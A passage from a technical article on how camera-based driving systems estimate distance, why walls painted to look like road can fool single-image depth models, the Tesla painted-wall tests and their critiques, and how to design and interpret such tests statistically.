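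With these controls in place, the three tested models stopped mentioning the removed object in their written reasons, but their paths did not always follow the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would move right to avoid a stopped truck. After the edit, it wrote that it would move left, but its path hardly changed. An artefact is unlikely to explain that mismatch, since the text and the path came from the same edited images.

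Human ratings cannot rule out artefacts entirely, because a network may respond to pixel patterns that people don't notice. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) used two further checks in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, a study of how people and models describe everyday photographs. They repeated all 1,306 removals with a very different inpainting model, and their main findings held. They also measured how much each edit had altered the picture outside the object's outline, in case removing larger objects caused more accidental changes. The amount of change correlated only weakly with object size (−0.17). Both checks would work equally well for driving images.

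Moving or adding an object is harder than removing one. Its size and height in the picture have to change together, because a camera-based model judges distance partly from them. In a closed-loop test, the simulator also has to draw the object from angles that the original cameras never recorded. *RECAST* (2026) ran the same planner, a version of GTRS, through reconstructed scenes and changed only the method of drawing the other vehicles. The planner avoided a collision in 22.2% of runs with one method and 63.0% with the other, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 26 to 56 percentage points. An engineer who sees a planner crash in a reconstructed scene should therefore redraw the vehicles with a second method before blaming the planner.

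## How cameras judge distance, and why a painted road can mislead them

A camera image shows the direction of each visible point but not its distance, so a driving system that relies on cameras has to work out distance from other cues. A road painted on a wall can test which cues the system uses, because a painting can reproduce the cues within a single picture but not the way a real road's image shifts when the camera moves or between two cameras in different positions.

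### Distance from one image and from two

*Monocular depth* is distance estimated from a single camera image. People judge distance from many cues, including haze, converging lines and one object partly hiding another. *DepthCues* (2024) tests image models on six of them. In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?* (2019), van Dijk and de Croon expected an obstacle's position in the image and its apparent size to matter most in street scenes.

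On a flat road, points further away appear closer to the horizon. If the camera is Y metres above the road and a point on the road appears y pixels below the horizon, the point's distance is

Z = fY / y

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. For a camera 1.5 m high with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a tyre that touches the road 30 pixels below the horizon is 50 m away. This flat-ground rule works for any object, familiar or not, but it gives wrong answers on a hill, when the camera tilts, or when the object isn't touching the ground.

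Apparent size gives a second estimate. An object H metres tall that fills h pixels is at a distance of

Z = fH / h

so a car 1.5 m tall that fills 30 pixels is also 50 m away. This rule doesn't need a flat road, but the system has to know the object's real size. Shadow and texture help in a looser way. A dark shadow marks the place where a car meets the road, and asphalt looks finer-grained further off, but neither gives a distance in metres by itself.

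The remaining two cues need a second image. *Disparity* is the shift of a point between two camera views. For two cameras B metres apart, a disparity of d pixels means a distance of

Z = fB / d

Motion works in a similar way with one camera. Suppose the car drives s metres straight ahead, and a stationary point moves from y to y′ pixels below the horizon. Its distance at the start was

Z = s y′ / (y′ − y)

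Both formulas work without assuming a flat road or an object of known size, but they require the system to find the same point in two images, which is hard on a blank surface. Disparity also shrinks with distance, and motion is little help in judging the distance of points close to the direction of travel because they hardly move in the image.

### Cars pasted in the wrong place

In ordinary driving images, a car's position and size both change with its distance, so van Dijk and de Croon separated the two to test four depth networks trained on KITTI, a German driving dataset. They cut cars out of some images and pasted them into empty spaces in others, as if each car had moved up to three times further away. In one set of images, they changed both position and size as they would change in reality, while in the other sets they changed only one.

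The four networks still estimated the distance roughly correctly when only the car's position changed, but none changed its estimate when only the car's size changed. This shows that they relied mainly on position. Their unchanged estimates weren't necessarily wrong, because a car that looks smaller on the same patch of road could simply be a smaller car.

A network that uses position also has to locate the horizon, which moves in the image whenever the car pitches. In MonoDepth, one of the networks, the horizon implied by the depth map moved only 0.6 pixels for every pixel the true horizon moved. If the camera tilts by about half a degree, as it might under braking, the horizon moves 10 pixels at the focal length above. A network that corrects for only six of those pixels would estimate the distance to a point 50 m away as 44 or 58 m, depending on the direction of the tilt.

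MonoDepth also used a shortcut to detect obstacles. When the researchers pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, both appeared in the depth map as flat road. Adding a black shadow underneath made the network detect them, although it detected the fridge only up to the gap between its doors. In a test with artificial shapes, a black bottom edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the average distance error below 10%, relative to a realistically textured shape. A white edge did not work, though it contrasted just as strongly with the road. Almost every car in KITTI has a dark shadow beneath it, so the network could learn to rely on the shadow. A wall painted to continue the road may well have no dark edge at its base.

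In 2017, Volvo's technical manager in Australia, David Pickett, told the broadcaster ABC that the company's animal detection system struggled with kangaroos because it used the ground as a reference. He said a kangaroo looked further away in mid-hop, then closer when it landed. The flat-ground rule predicts large errors of this kind. A kangaroo standing 30 m ahead has its feet 50 pixels below the horizon. If it jumps half a metre off the road, its feet appear only 33 pixels below the horizon, and the rule gives a distance of 45 m. If it jumps a metre, the rule gives 90 m.

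### Do newer models use the same cues?

*How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* (2023), the first repeat of van Dijk and de Croon's tests, suggests that depth networks have come to rely less on the point where an object meets the ground. It tested DPT, a transformer-based network, which still used that point but also used apparent size, coped better with camera pitch, and detected the fridge without a shadow. DPT was also trained on larger and more varied data, so the improvement may have little to do with its design.

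No one seems to have published a repeat of van Dijk and de Croon's experiment on the depth networks of 2025 and 2026. These networks do very well on the kind of images that the experiment started from. In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 recent models that estimate distance in metres. When given the camera's details, one of the models, MoGe-3, failed badly on only 0.3% of KITTI images. This result doesn't show which cue MoGe-3 used, because the cues give the same distance in those images.

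The closest recent evidence comes from vision-language models, which form the basis of some driving models but are not depth networks. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) asked 11 of them which of two objects was closer. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 94% of the time in computer-drawn scenes where size and position both agreed with the true depth. Its accuracy fell to 50% when size was misleading and to 43% when position was misleading. Misleading position lowered accuracy more than misleading size in eight of the 11 models. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) also finds that such models use both cues as shortcuts.

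Distance estimates can also be wrong because the camera height has changed. If a network has learned a height of 1.5 m and is used in a car whose camera is at 1.2 m, the flat-ground rule turns a true 50 m into 62.5 m. According to *CHARM3R* (2025), detectors that predict depth directly and detectors that calculate it from the ground err in opposite directions as the camera height changes. A team could therefore get evidence of which method its own model relies on by raising the camera and checking whether the estimated distances grow or shrink.

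### A painted wall 50 metres ahead

The same camera, 1.5 m high with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, now faces a wall 50 m away, painted so that the road appears to continue. One painted point, perhaps the end of a lane marking, appears 10 pixels below the horizon. The flat-ground rule gives a distance of 1,000 × 1.5 / 10 = 150 m for that point.

The paint is on the wall, one metre above the ground and half a metre below the camera. As the car approaches, the paint moves down the image much faster than a real point 150 m away would. The table compares the two and gives the disparity for a pair of cameras 0.3 m apart.

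| Distance to wall (m) | Painted point: pixels below horizon | Painted point: flat-ground reading (m) | Real point: pixels below horizon | Real point: distance (m) | Disparity of wall (pixels) | Disparity of real point (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 150 | 10 | 150 | 6 | 2 |
| 40 | 12.5 | 120 | 10.7 | 140 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| 25 | 20 | 75 | 12 | 125 | 12 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 50 | 30 | 13.6 | 110 | 30 | 2.7 |

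No single image, whether taken at 50 m or any other distance, shows that the flat-ground rule is failing. If the painter put the horizon at the camera's height, the painted lane edges line up with the real ones all the way to the wall, as long as the car stays in line with them. Checking against apparent size doesn't help either. A 3 m tall truck painted as if it were 150 m away is 20 pixels tall when seen from 50 m. The size rule therefore gives 150 m, the same as the flat-ground rule, because the painter matched the truck's size to its position.

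Disparity reveals the painting immediately. At 50 m, the wall has a disparity of 6 pixels, while a real road point at 150 m would have only 2. If the painted point appears three times as far away as the wall, the difference in pixels is 200 divided by the wall's distance in metres, so it is still 2 pixels at 100 m.

Estimating distance from motion takes longer, because the car has to move before there is anything to compare. After 25 m, the painted point is 20 pixels below the horizon instead of 10, and the motion formula gives 25 × 20 / 10 = 50 m, the true distance of the wall at the start. Over the same 25 m, the flat-ground reading falls by 75 m. A system that compared successive readings with the distance driven would detect the contradiction, but one that treats every image separately would not.

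Whether this is soon enough depends on the car's speed. At 72 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 39 m to stop. If it starts comparing images at 50 m, the painted point is 2 pixels out of place by 39 m, which a good tracker should be able to measure. At 108 km/h, the car needs about 79 m to stop. At that distance the disparity gap is 2.5 pixels, but the motion gap is just under 1 pixel if the car started comparing images at 100 m, so disparity leaves more margin at high speed.

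A single image can still contain other evidence that a painted road is a wall, such as the wall's edges, its shadow or the scenery behind it. In *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) show a street scene with a painted illusion that Depth Anything V2, a widely used single-image depth model, correctly estimated as flat road. When they cropped the image to the painted area, its depth map showed obstacles that weren't there. Something similar could happen as a car approaches a wall. A wall 6 m wide and 3 m high fills 120 by 60 pixels at 50 m and 600 by 300 pixels at 10 m, so the surroundings that reveal it move towards the edges of the image. The evidence from a single image may therefore get weaker as the car gets closer, while the evidence from motion and disparity gets stronger.

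### How well depth models handle illusions

*3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how different kinds of model respond to surfaces that look three-dimensional but aren't. Its dataset covers five types of illusion: paintings on walls and floors, printed or drawn pictures, videos on screens, holograms, and mirrors. The test set has 617 real frames from 72 scenes and covers only the first three types. The researchers recorded the frames with a small stereo camera and measured the true distances with a lidar depth camera.

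The main score is the share of pixels whose disparity is wrong by more than 2 pixels. Single-image models have no second view, so the researchers converted their depth estimates to disparities.

| Model | Input | Off by more than 2 pixels (%) | Off by more than 5 pixels (%) | Within 25% of true depth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | One image | 61 | 31 | 93 |
| Depth Pro, fitted to the true depths | One image | 45 | 25 | 94 |
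| DUSt3R | Several views | 53 | 37 | 87 |
| VGGT | Several views | 53 | 37 | 78 |
| RAFT-Stereo | Stereo pair | 24 | 3 | 99 |
| Selective-RAFT | Stereo pair | 23 | 3 | 100 |
| Yao and colleagues' combined model | Stereo pair | 27 | 4 | 100 |

Stereo models did far better, but the 61% for Depth Anything V2 exaggerates how far off its depth estimates were. They were within 25% of the true depth for 93% of the pixels. At close range, disparities are large, so a 2-pixel error changes the estimated depth very little. For example, with cameras 6 cm apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a surface 1 m away has a disparity of 60 pixels, and a 2-pixel error puts the depth estimate off by only about 3 cm.

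The test also lacks a control, such as the same wall without the painting. On ordinary surfaces in Booster, an indoor dataset which Yao and colleagues also tested, Depth Anything V2 was off by more than 2 pixels for 47% of the pixels. The two datasets differ in scenes and image resolution, so subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't be valid. But much of the 61% could be ordinary imprecision.

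It is also unclear which models Yao and colleagues fine-tuned on their illusion dataset, because they write only that they fine-tuned "the models". When Nguyen and colleagues reprinted the results, they marked only the combined model as fine-tuned. If the stereo models had been fine-tuned on illusions and the single-image models had not, the comparison would be unfair. RAFT-Stereo's error rate on Booster was 17.6% in Yao and colleagues' study and 17.8% in *Stereo Anywhere* (Bartolomei, Tosi and colleagues, 2024), which used a version trained only on synthetic scenes. The similarity is weak evidence that Yao and colleagues also used a version that had not been fine-tuned on illusions.

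Bartolomei and colleagues avoid the problem in their own illusion test, MonoTrap, which has 26 scenes where flat patterns create apparent holes in walls and floors or make a surface look transparent. RAFT-Stereo, again trained only on synthetic scenes, had an average relative error of 5%, compared with 53% for Depth Anything V2 and 48% for Depth Pro.

Part of that gap comes from how the researchers scored the single-image models. These models gave depths without a scale, so the researchers stretched and shifted each depth map to fit the true depths, and the illusions distorted the fit. A fitting method that ignores outliers reduced the errors to 28% and 21%. These were still at least four times as high as RAFT-Stereo's, so stereo's advantage on illusions doesn't depend on training on them.

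But a picture on a flat surface doesn't always produce false depth. Jiang and colleagues used recordings of boards one to two metres away, some covered in posters. Their 11 models nearly always got the boards' overall shape right, but they placed the ones with posters too near, underestimating distance by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.3. On a road, that error would make a car brake early. The boards with and without posters came from separate recordings, so the posters may not be the cause of the error. The posters were also ordinary ones, not designed to make the board look like open space.

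### Glass and mirrors

Stereo models can also misjudge distance. When both cameras face a window, they capture the room behind the glass, so the model matches the room correctly and gives the distance to the room instead of the window. With a mirror, it matches the reflection and gives distances that extend behind the wall. Repeating patterns such as stripes can also cause errors, because the model may match one stripe with its neighbour.

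Yao and colleagues' results on Booster show how much stereo loses on transparent surfaces.

| Model | Ordinary surfaces: off by more than 2 pixels (%) | Transparent surfaces: off by more than 2 pixels (%) | Transparent surfaces: average error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | 47 | 78 | 7.2 |
| Depth Pro, fitted to the true depths | 53 | 64 | 6.0 |
| Selective-RAFT | 15 | 70 | 10.1 |
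| Yao and colleagues' combined model | 10 | 57 | 7.3 |

The results on glass only partly reverse those on illusions. Selective-RAFT gets much worse on glass, but Depth Anything V2 still has more pixels off by more than 2. Depth Anything V2's average error is smaller, probably because its mistakes are less extreme. Depth Pro beats Selective-RAFT on both measures, with the help of the true depths.

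Single-image and stereo models fail on different surfaces, so combining them makes sense. Bartolomei and colleagues built a model that uses Depth Anything V2 alongside stereo matching. On Booster as a whole, it roughly halved RAFT-Stereo's error rate, from 17.8% to 9.0%. On MonoTrap, where Depth Anything V2 was badly wrong, the combined model's error was 3.5%, slightly below RAFT-Stereo's 5%. The combined model had evidently learned to disregard the single-image estimate when the stereo evidence contradicted it.

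### From a tabletop to a road

These tests took place at close range, whereas a driving system has to recognise a wall at 50 or 100 m. Nguyen and colleagues describe Yao's test scenes as tabletops and indoor walls. In MonoTrap, a relative error of 53% corresponded to a typical error of only 0.36 m, so most surfaces were probably about a metre away or less.

Stereo's advantage shrinks a great deal over that distance. With cameras 6 cm apart, a wall 1 m away painted to look 3 m away has a disparity of 60 pixels instead of 20. For the road wall at 50 m, the difference is only 4 pixels, even though the cameras are five times as far apart. A 2-pixel error changes the estimated distance by about 3 cm on the tabletop, but could make the road wall seem 75 m away. A mounting fault that turns one camera by a tenth of a degree relative to the other shifts disparities by about 1.7 pixels. Stereo should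 still expose the painting at 50 m, but it needs careful calibration, and the low error rates measured indoors don't guarantee that it will.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that stereo models do well on richly textured illusions because the texture looks consistent from both cameras. A plain white wall would give a stereo model much less to match, so it could be harder to detect than one painted to look like a road.

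The failures of single-image models in laboratory tests seem likely to carry over to painted walls on real roads, and could get worse. Nearly every road in a driving dataset continues beyond the next 50 m, so a model trained on that data may predict that the painted road does too. However, a moving car collects dozens of images as it approaches the wall, while the laboratory tests scored these models on one image at a time. Tests that drive real cars at painted walls include this motion.

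### A shortcut or a reasonable guess?

A good painting can mislead even a model that has learned well. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes human illusions as by-products of rules that usually help people interpret what they see, and the flat-ground rule is similarly useful. In Zou and Marttinen's photographs, when one object was clearly lower in the image than the other, it was nearer in 76% of pairs. If a model has only one image and the painting fills most of it, "road" is the best available answer, and the mistake comes from missing sensor information.

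Many single images contain evidence of the painting, so having only one image excuses fewer errors than it may seem. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small add-on for Depth Anything V2 on 421 images of street art and similar illusions. On Yao's test, this reduced the share of pixels off by more than 2 from 61% to 27%, close to the stereo models' results, while still using one image. The original model could evidently have made better use of the image. The new version may have learned a different shortcut, such as treating anything that looks like street art as flat. The researchers have not yet tested it on real potholes, kerbs or speed bumps, which it must not treat as flat.

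Zou and Marttinen found that in the scenes where vertical position was misleading, a probe could read the correct depth order from Qwen3-VL-8B's internal signals 99% of the time, but the model answered correctly only 43% of the time. Strengthening that signal raised accuracy to 71%. The model had the correct depth information but gave more weight to vertical position, so its errors came from relying on the wrong cue, not from guessing reasonably with limited evidence.

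DUSt3R and VGGT are the most relevant examples for driving, because they receive more than one view and could use the shift between them. On ordinary Booster surfaces, 12% of VGGT's pixels were off by more than 5, compared with 9% of RAFT-Stereo's. On the illusions, the figures were 37% and 3%. General imprecision can't easily explain why the gap widened so much. Yao and colleagues attribute it to a strong bias towards single-image cues, which seems the most likely explanation.

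A system given two cameras, or a sequence of frames, doesn't necessarily compare the views to judge distance. An engineer can test this by keeping one view of a road scene fixed and shifting the other so that the disparities match those of a wall 50 m away. If the estimated distance stays at 150 m, the system is still relying on cues within a single image.

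## Running and reading a painted-wall test

A developer can feed altered images to its own software, but an outsider who wants to know how a car responds to a road painted on a wall has to build the wall and drive the car at it. Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, did this in March 2025. Most of the argument that followed was about whether he had run the test fairly, which is easier to judge than what the crash shows about the cues the car was using.

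### Rober's trials

Rober's wall stood across the road and showed a picture of the road, sky and surroundings, which PetaPixel's *Tesla Autopilot Car Drove Into a Giant Photo of a Road* describes as a giant photo. He drove a Tesla Model Y toward it at 40 mph (64 km/h) on Autopilot, an older driver-assistance feature that steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver. The Model Y, which relies on cameras, went through the wall "without even a slight tap on the brakes", as Rober put it (George, 2025, *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall (Updated)*). A Lexus test car fitted with a lidar made by Luminar stopped in front of the wall.

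The same video included trials with a child-sized mannequin, which ZME Science summarised.

| Trial | Model Y on Autopilot | Lexus with lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Mannequin standing in the road | Avoided it | Detected it |
| Mannequin moving suddenly into the road | Avoided it | Detected it |
| Mannequin in fog | Hit it | Detected it |
| Mannequin in heavy rain | Hit it | Detected it |
| Painted wall | Hit it | Stopped |

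The Model Y's three failures may not have the same cause. The mannequin may not have been visible in fog and heavy rain, but the cameras had a good view of the wall in clear daylight.

A lidar measures the distance to a surface regardless of what is painted on it, which probably explains why the Lexus stopped. But the two cars also ran different software. Singh, in *New 'Wile E. Coyote' Wall Video*, describes the Lexus as running "some sort of basic autonomy or safety software". A car that brakes for every laser reflection ahead would pass all five trials, but it might also brake for a drifting plastic bag. A fair comparison would therefore also count unnecessary stops.

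### The objections

Some viewers claimed that Autopilot was off because the car's display lacked the usual graphics at the moment of the crash. Hawkins recounts in *Mark Rober's Tesla video was more than a little weird* that Rober then released raw footage, which shows Autopilot on a few seconds before the crash and apparently switching off just before impact. According to The Express Tribune, Rober said that Autopilot switched off 17 frames before the car hit the wall and that his feet were not on the brake or the accelerator.

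The switch-off came too late to have caused the crash. A car travelling at speed v, with a reaction time t and a braking deceleration a, needs

stopping distance = vt + v² / 2a

A car at 40 mph travels 17.9 metres per second. If its system reacts in half a second and brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 32 m to stop: 9 m before the brakes act and 23 m while braking. If the footage ran at 30 frames a second, 17 frames is 0.57 seconds, in which the car covers about 10 m. Even with full braking from that point, it would have hit the wall at about 30 mph.

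Autopilot had also switched off late in earlier crashes. Hawkins notes that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, found 16 crashes with stationary emergency vehicles in which Autopilot switched off less than a second before impact. The regulator found no evidence of bad intentions, and Tesla counts a crash within five seconds of a switch-off as an Autopilot crash.

Another complaint is about the editing. Rober turns Autopilot on at 39 mph in the video but at 42 mph in the raw footage, so he probably filmed more than one run. Hawkins considers this normal for a YouTube video, but it matters for the statistics because the two clips don't show how many runs there were or how the others ended.

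Luminar's part in the video also drew suspicion. The company lent the Lexus, its logo appears throughout, and for a time it promoted the video on its website. According to Futurism, the YouTuber Kevin Paffrath alleged that Luminar was paying Rober. Rober's notes to the video say he received no compensation. Luminar's commercial interest is a good reason to want an independent repeat of the test, but it doesn't explain why the Tesla failed to brake. The cartoon-shaped hole that the car left, which Rober had apparently cut in advance, doesn't explain it either. If anything, a visible seam in the picture would have made the wall easier to detect.

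A more serious problem is that Rober tested Autopilot rather than Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that still requires supervision. According to a post on Brad Templeton's blog, Brad Ideas, nobody should expect a driver aid like Autopilot to handle such a wall, and Rober should have tested the current state of the art. A reader replied that vast numbers of older Teslas were still on the road. Rober called the difference between Autopilot and FSD "insignificant", according to the accessories seller Shop4Tesla.

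### Newer software, newer hardware

Two repeats of the test, both using FSD, followed within two weeks. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) describes Kyle Paul's test on a closed course, with a wall supported by a truck. He drove one car with Hardware 3, Tesla's older cameras and computer, and one with the newer Hardware 4. Notebookcheck's *Model Y HW3 vs HW4 fake wall crash test* describes a second comparison, between two cars of the same model.

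| Test | Car | Software | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rober | Model Y | Autopilot | Hit the wall |
| Paul | 2022 Model Y, Hardware 3 | FSD 12.5.4.2 | Driver had to brake in every run |
| Paul | Cybertruck, Hardware 4 | FSD 13.2.8 | Stopped in every run |
| Second comparison | 2022 Model Y, Hardware 3 | Latest FSD for that hardware | Driver braked in two runs, then let the car hit the wall in a third |
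| Second comparison | 2024 Model Y, Hardware 4 | Newer FSD | Stopped in every run |

Rober's guess that FSD would make little difference was right for Hardware 3 but wrong for Hardware 4. The results also show that a car with only cameras can detect a painted wall, at least in some cases.

The tests don't show why the newer cars stopped. Hardware 4 has sharper cameras and a faster computer, and it ran newer software. Singh suggests that resolution could have made the difference but considers this unclear. It is plausible because, as the car approaches, a painted point moves out of place by twice as many pixels if the camera has twice as many across the same view. But sharper images would also show the edges of the wall more clearly, and a car that stopped because of those edges would be using a different cue.

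Paul's Cybertruck had two further advantages. MotorBiscuit points out that the truck made its runs in the evening, against a wall with daylight colours, so the picture may no longer have matched its surroundings. The Cybertruck is also taller than the Model Y. If its camera was 30 cm above the correct height for the picture's perspective, a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels would have seen the painted horizon 6 pixels too low from 50 m away. The second comparison avoids the height problem by using two Model Ys, but it may not be the work of an independent team, since Notebookcheck credits its picture to Paul.

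All these results are for software that Tesla has since replaced. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* describes a 2026 release for Hardware 4 cars that renames Autopilot "Self-Driving" on the car's display. No one seems to have published a painted-wall test of the 2026 software. The closest evidence for older cars is an August 2026 video, reported by Electrek, of a Hardware 3 Tesla running FSD v14.1 Lite and driving over a log at 32 mph without braking. The road was wet and foggy, and a log is much lower than a wall, so the video is weak evidence of how the car would respond to a painted wall.

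### Why a car might hit the wall

A collision shows that the system as a whole failed to stop the car in time. At least four faults could cause that failure, and each would leave a different trace in the car's logs.

| Explanation | What the logs would show |
|---|---|
| No usable distance evidence | Nothing in the system places a surface at the wall's distance until it is too late to stop |
| Appearance outweighs the evidence | An internal signal gives the wall's distance, but the output is still open road |
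| An obstacle filter | The detector reports an object, and a later step discards it |
| A pedal override | The system requests braking while the driver is pressing the accelerator |

Only the second of these is clearly a case of the wrong cue. Developers may have the software filter out some stationary objects because a car that brakes for every bridge and overhead sign is also dangerous. Overrides exist because a driver sometimes has good reason to keep going.

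The public evidence is limited but counts somewhat against the last two explanations. In Paul's runs, Carscoops reports, the Hardware 3 car did not detect the wall until it was inches away, possibly with its parking sensors. If the system had detected the wall earlier and a filter had discarded it, the wall might have appeared on the display, unless the filter acted before the display. Rober's statement about his feet counts against an override in his run, and an accidental pedal press is unlikely to explain all the repeated failures of Hardware 3 cars.

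Driving more slowly can help separate the first two. At 10 mph a car can stop in about 4 m, so it can come within 10 m of the wall and still have time to stop. At that distance the painted points are far out of place, so a car that still hits the wall had ample evidence in its images but either could not use it or gave more weight to the wall's appearance.

Deciding between those two requires access to the model. An engineer could train a probe to estimate the distance to ordinary surfaces using the network's internal signals, then apply it to the recorded approach. If the probe puts the wall 50 m away while the planned path continues through it, the network has the information and isn't using it. The car's display can't replace this check, because the path may not depend on the objects the display shows.

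### Four walls instead of one

Rober's wall differed from an empty road in several ways at once, and he had no other wall to compare it with. A better test would use four walls of the same size, in the same place:

- a plain grey wall
- a wall with an unrelated picture, such as a bookcase
- a wall with the road picture at the wrong scale
- a wall with the road picture matched to the scene

The wrong-scale picture keeps the road's colours and textures but not its geometry. If the real lane is 3.5 m wide and the painted one is 2.8 m wide at the base of the wall, each edge of the lane jumps inwards by 35 cm there. From 50 m away, the jump is 7 pixels for the same example camera.

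The pattern of stops and collisions would then say something about the cue.

| How the car decides | Plain wall | Unrelated picture | Wrong-scale road | Matched road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from motion or disparity | Stops, perhaps late | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Whether the lines ahead join up | Stops | Stops | Stops | Hits |
| Whether the surface looks like road | Stops | Stops | Hits | Hits |
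| Ignores all stationary obstacles | Hits | Hits | Hits | Hits |

Real results will be less clear-cut, because a plain wall has little texture to match and a pale one can look like sky. ZME Science attributes a fatal 2016 crash to Autopilot mistaking the side of a white truck trailer for open sky. A car that stops for the bookcase but hits the plain wall may have the same problem.

The tester should repeat the runs at several speeds, since a faster car has to detect the wall much earlier. The table gives the distance at which the car must begin to react, assuming a dry road and the same hard braking as before.

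| Speed | System reacting in 0.5 s | Driver reacting in 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 4 m | 8 m |
| 25 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 40 mph | 32 m | 50 m |
| 55 mph | 55 m | 80 m |

At 40 mph, a car needs 32 m to stop, so a system that first detects the wall at 25 m has detected it too late, even if it then brakes perfectly. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the stopping distance rises to 49 m. Logging the distance of first detection in every run therefore gives more information than recording only whether the car stopped.

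Lighting needs the same care. A reasonable minimum would be runs at midday, in low sun and at dusk, with a new photograph of the scene for each. Otherwise the test will repeat the mismatch in Paul's evening runs. At dusk, headlights will also light up the wall as they never would a distant road. The picture also has to suit the height of each car's camera.

Some runs should have no wall, because a system that brakes on every run would otherwise get a perfect score. The tester should put the runs in random order and publish all of them, with the hardware and software versions, pedal and steering inputs, distance estimates, detected objects and brake commands. A soft wall lets a run continue to the end. If the driver intervenes, the run counts as a failure only if the car was already too close to the wall to stop. For example, if the driver brakes 60 m from the wall at 40 mph, the system might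 still have stopped the car in time.

### How many runs are enough

One collision in one run disproves the claim that the car always stops, but it is weak evidence about how often the car fails. If the true failure rate were 5%, a single run would end in a collision one time in twenty, so we can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is at least 5%. If Rober had made five runs and shown one that failed, the lower limit would fall to about 1%.

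A perfect record is also less impressive than it sounds. If a car stops in all n runs, the highest failure rate p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

| Stops in a row | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

If a car stops in every one of a large number of runs, the upper limit on its plausible failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. The Hardware 4 cars stopped every time, but they made only a handful of runs, so their results are compatible with quite frequent failures.

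The difference between the two generations of hardware is better supported than either failure rate. The Hardware 3 car in the second comparison failed all three of its runs. If the Hardware 4 car also made three runs, and the hardware made no difference, the chance that the older car would have all three failures is 1 in 20. Paul's runs split the same way, which makes luck an even less likely explanation.

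These calculations assume that each run is an independent sample of the conditions of interest. Three hundred runs at one wall on one afternoon may be close to a single result, like frames from a single drive, and would put an upper bound on the failure rate only for that wall in that light. Thirty runs at each of ten sites would be more useful, provided the tester reports each site separately.

Four walls, four speeds and three kinds of light make 48 combinations, or 480 runs if each is tested ten times. A sensible plan is to test each combination two or three times, then concentrate further runs on the matched wall at the speeds where the results are mixed.

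### Would a person stop?

Singh thinks there is a good chance that the same wall would fool some human drivers. That may be right, but no one seems to have published measurements.

Binocular vision gives people some of the evidence they would need to detect a painted wall. With eyes 6.5 cm apart, the difference in disparity between a wall at 50 m and a real road surface at 150 m is about 3 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). Many people can detect differences of less than one arcminute in an eye test. An alert driver might therefore notice the wall from 50 m, which is just far enough to stop at 40 mph. A driver glancing at a phone, or expecting from experience that the road will continue, might not notice it in time.

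Measuring how well people notice the wall is harder than testing a car. A driving simulator with an ordinary flat screen shows both eyes the same image, so it would remove one of the main cues. On a track, volunteers could sit in the passenger seat and press a button when they notice something wrong, and their distance from the wall at that moment could be compared with the 50 m in the table. Each volunteer can be surprised only once, so showing that fewer than 1% of people miss the wall would take about 300 volunteers.

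Even with such a figure, matching human drivers would be a doubtful standard, because a car could match ordinary drivers and still drive badly. People speed, for example. Woodard (2026), in *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, describes a study in which FSD overtook bicycles, exceeded speed limits and misidentified road signs, and jokes that this makes it more human.

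Machine errors also repeat in a way that human errors don't. Where one human driver in twenty might miss the wall, every car with the same software version and cameras may miss it, until someone removes the wall or updates the software.

Drivers using Autopilot or FSD are supposed to catch the system's mistakes. Suppose the system and the driver each miss 5% of painted walls. If their errors were independent, they would both miss the same wall only 0.25% of the time. But if the same convincing pictures fool both, they could miss the same wall close to 5% of the time. The driver is a weaker backup when a wall fools people too, which is a reason to expect more of the car.

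Testing people on the same wall is more useful for judging whether the test is fair than for finding out which cue the car used. If most attentive people also miss the wall, we learn little from the collision about how the car compares with a good driver. The collision could still show that the car failed to use motion or disparity that its cameras had recorded, and the same fault might matter when a pale trailer is across the road.

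## Searching for other scenes that expose a wrong cue

A painted wall only tests whether a car judges distance from appearance. To find cues that nobody suspected, testers have to search more widely. They can look for real scenes that are ordinary but rare, design scenes to make the model err, or generate scenes with a learned simulator. Failures in rare but ordinary scenes are the most informative about normal driving, because a car could encounter those scenes on the road. Failures in designed or generated scenes are easier to collect but harder to interpret.

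### Pedestrians in reflective clothing

Reflective clothing helps human drivers see pedestrians at night, so few testers would list it as a hazard. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested it for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. They drove three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin crossing the road in the dark and recorded how much automatic emergency braking slowed each car.

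The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips 3 cm wide on the limbs and joints, where they help people recognise a walking human. The researchers also varied the street lighting between none, 10 lux and 20 lux, the level US guidance recommends at crossings.

| Car | Trials | Trials ending in a collision | Average speed reduction |
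|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 55 | 84% | 22% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 59 | 88% | 41% |
| Subaru Forester | 53 | 2% | 98% |

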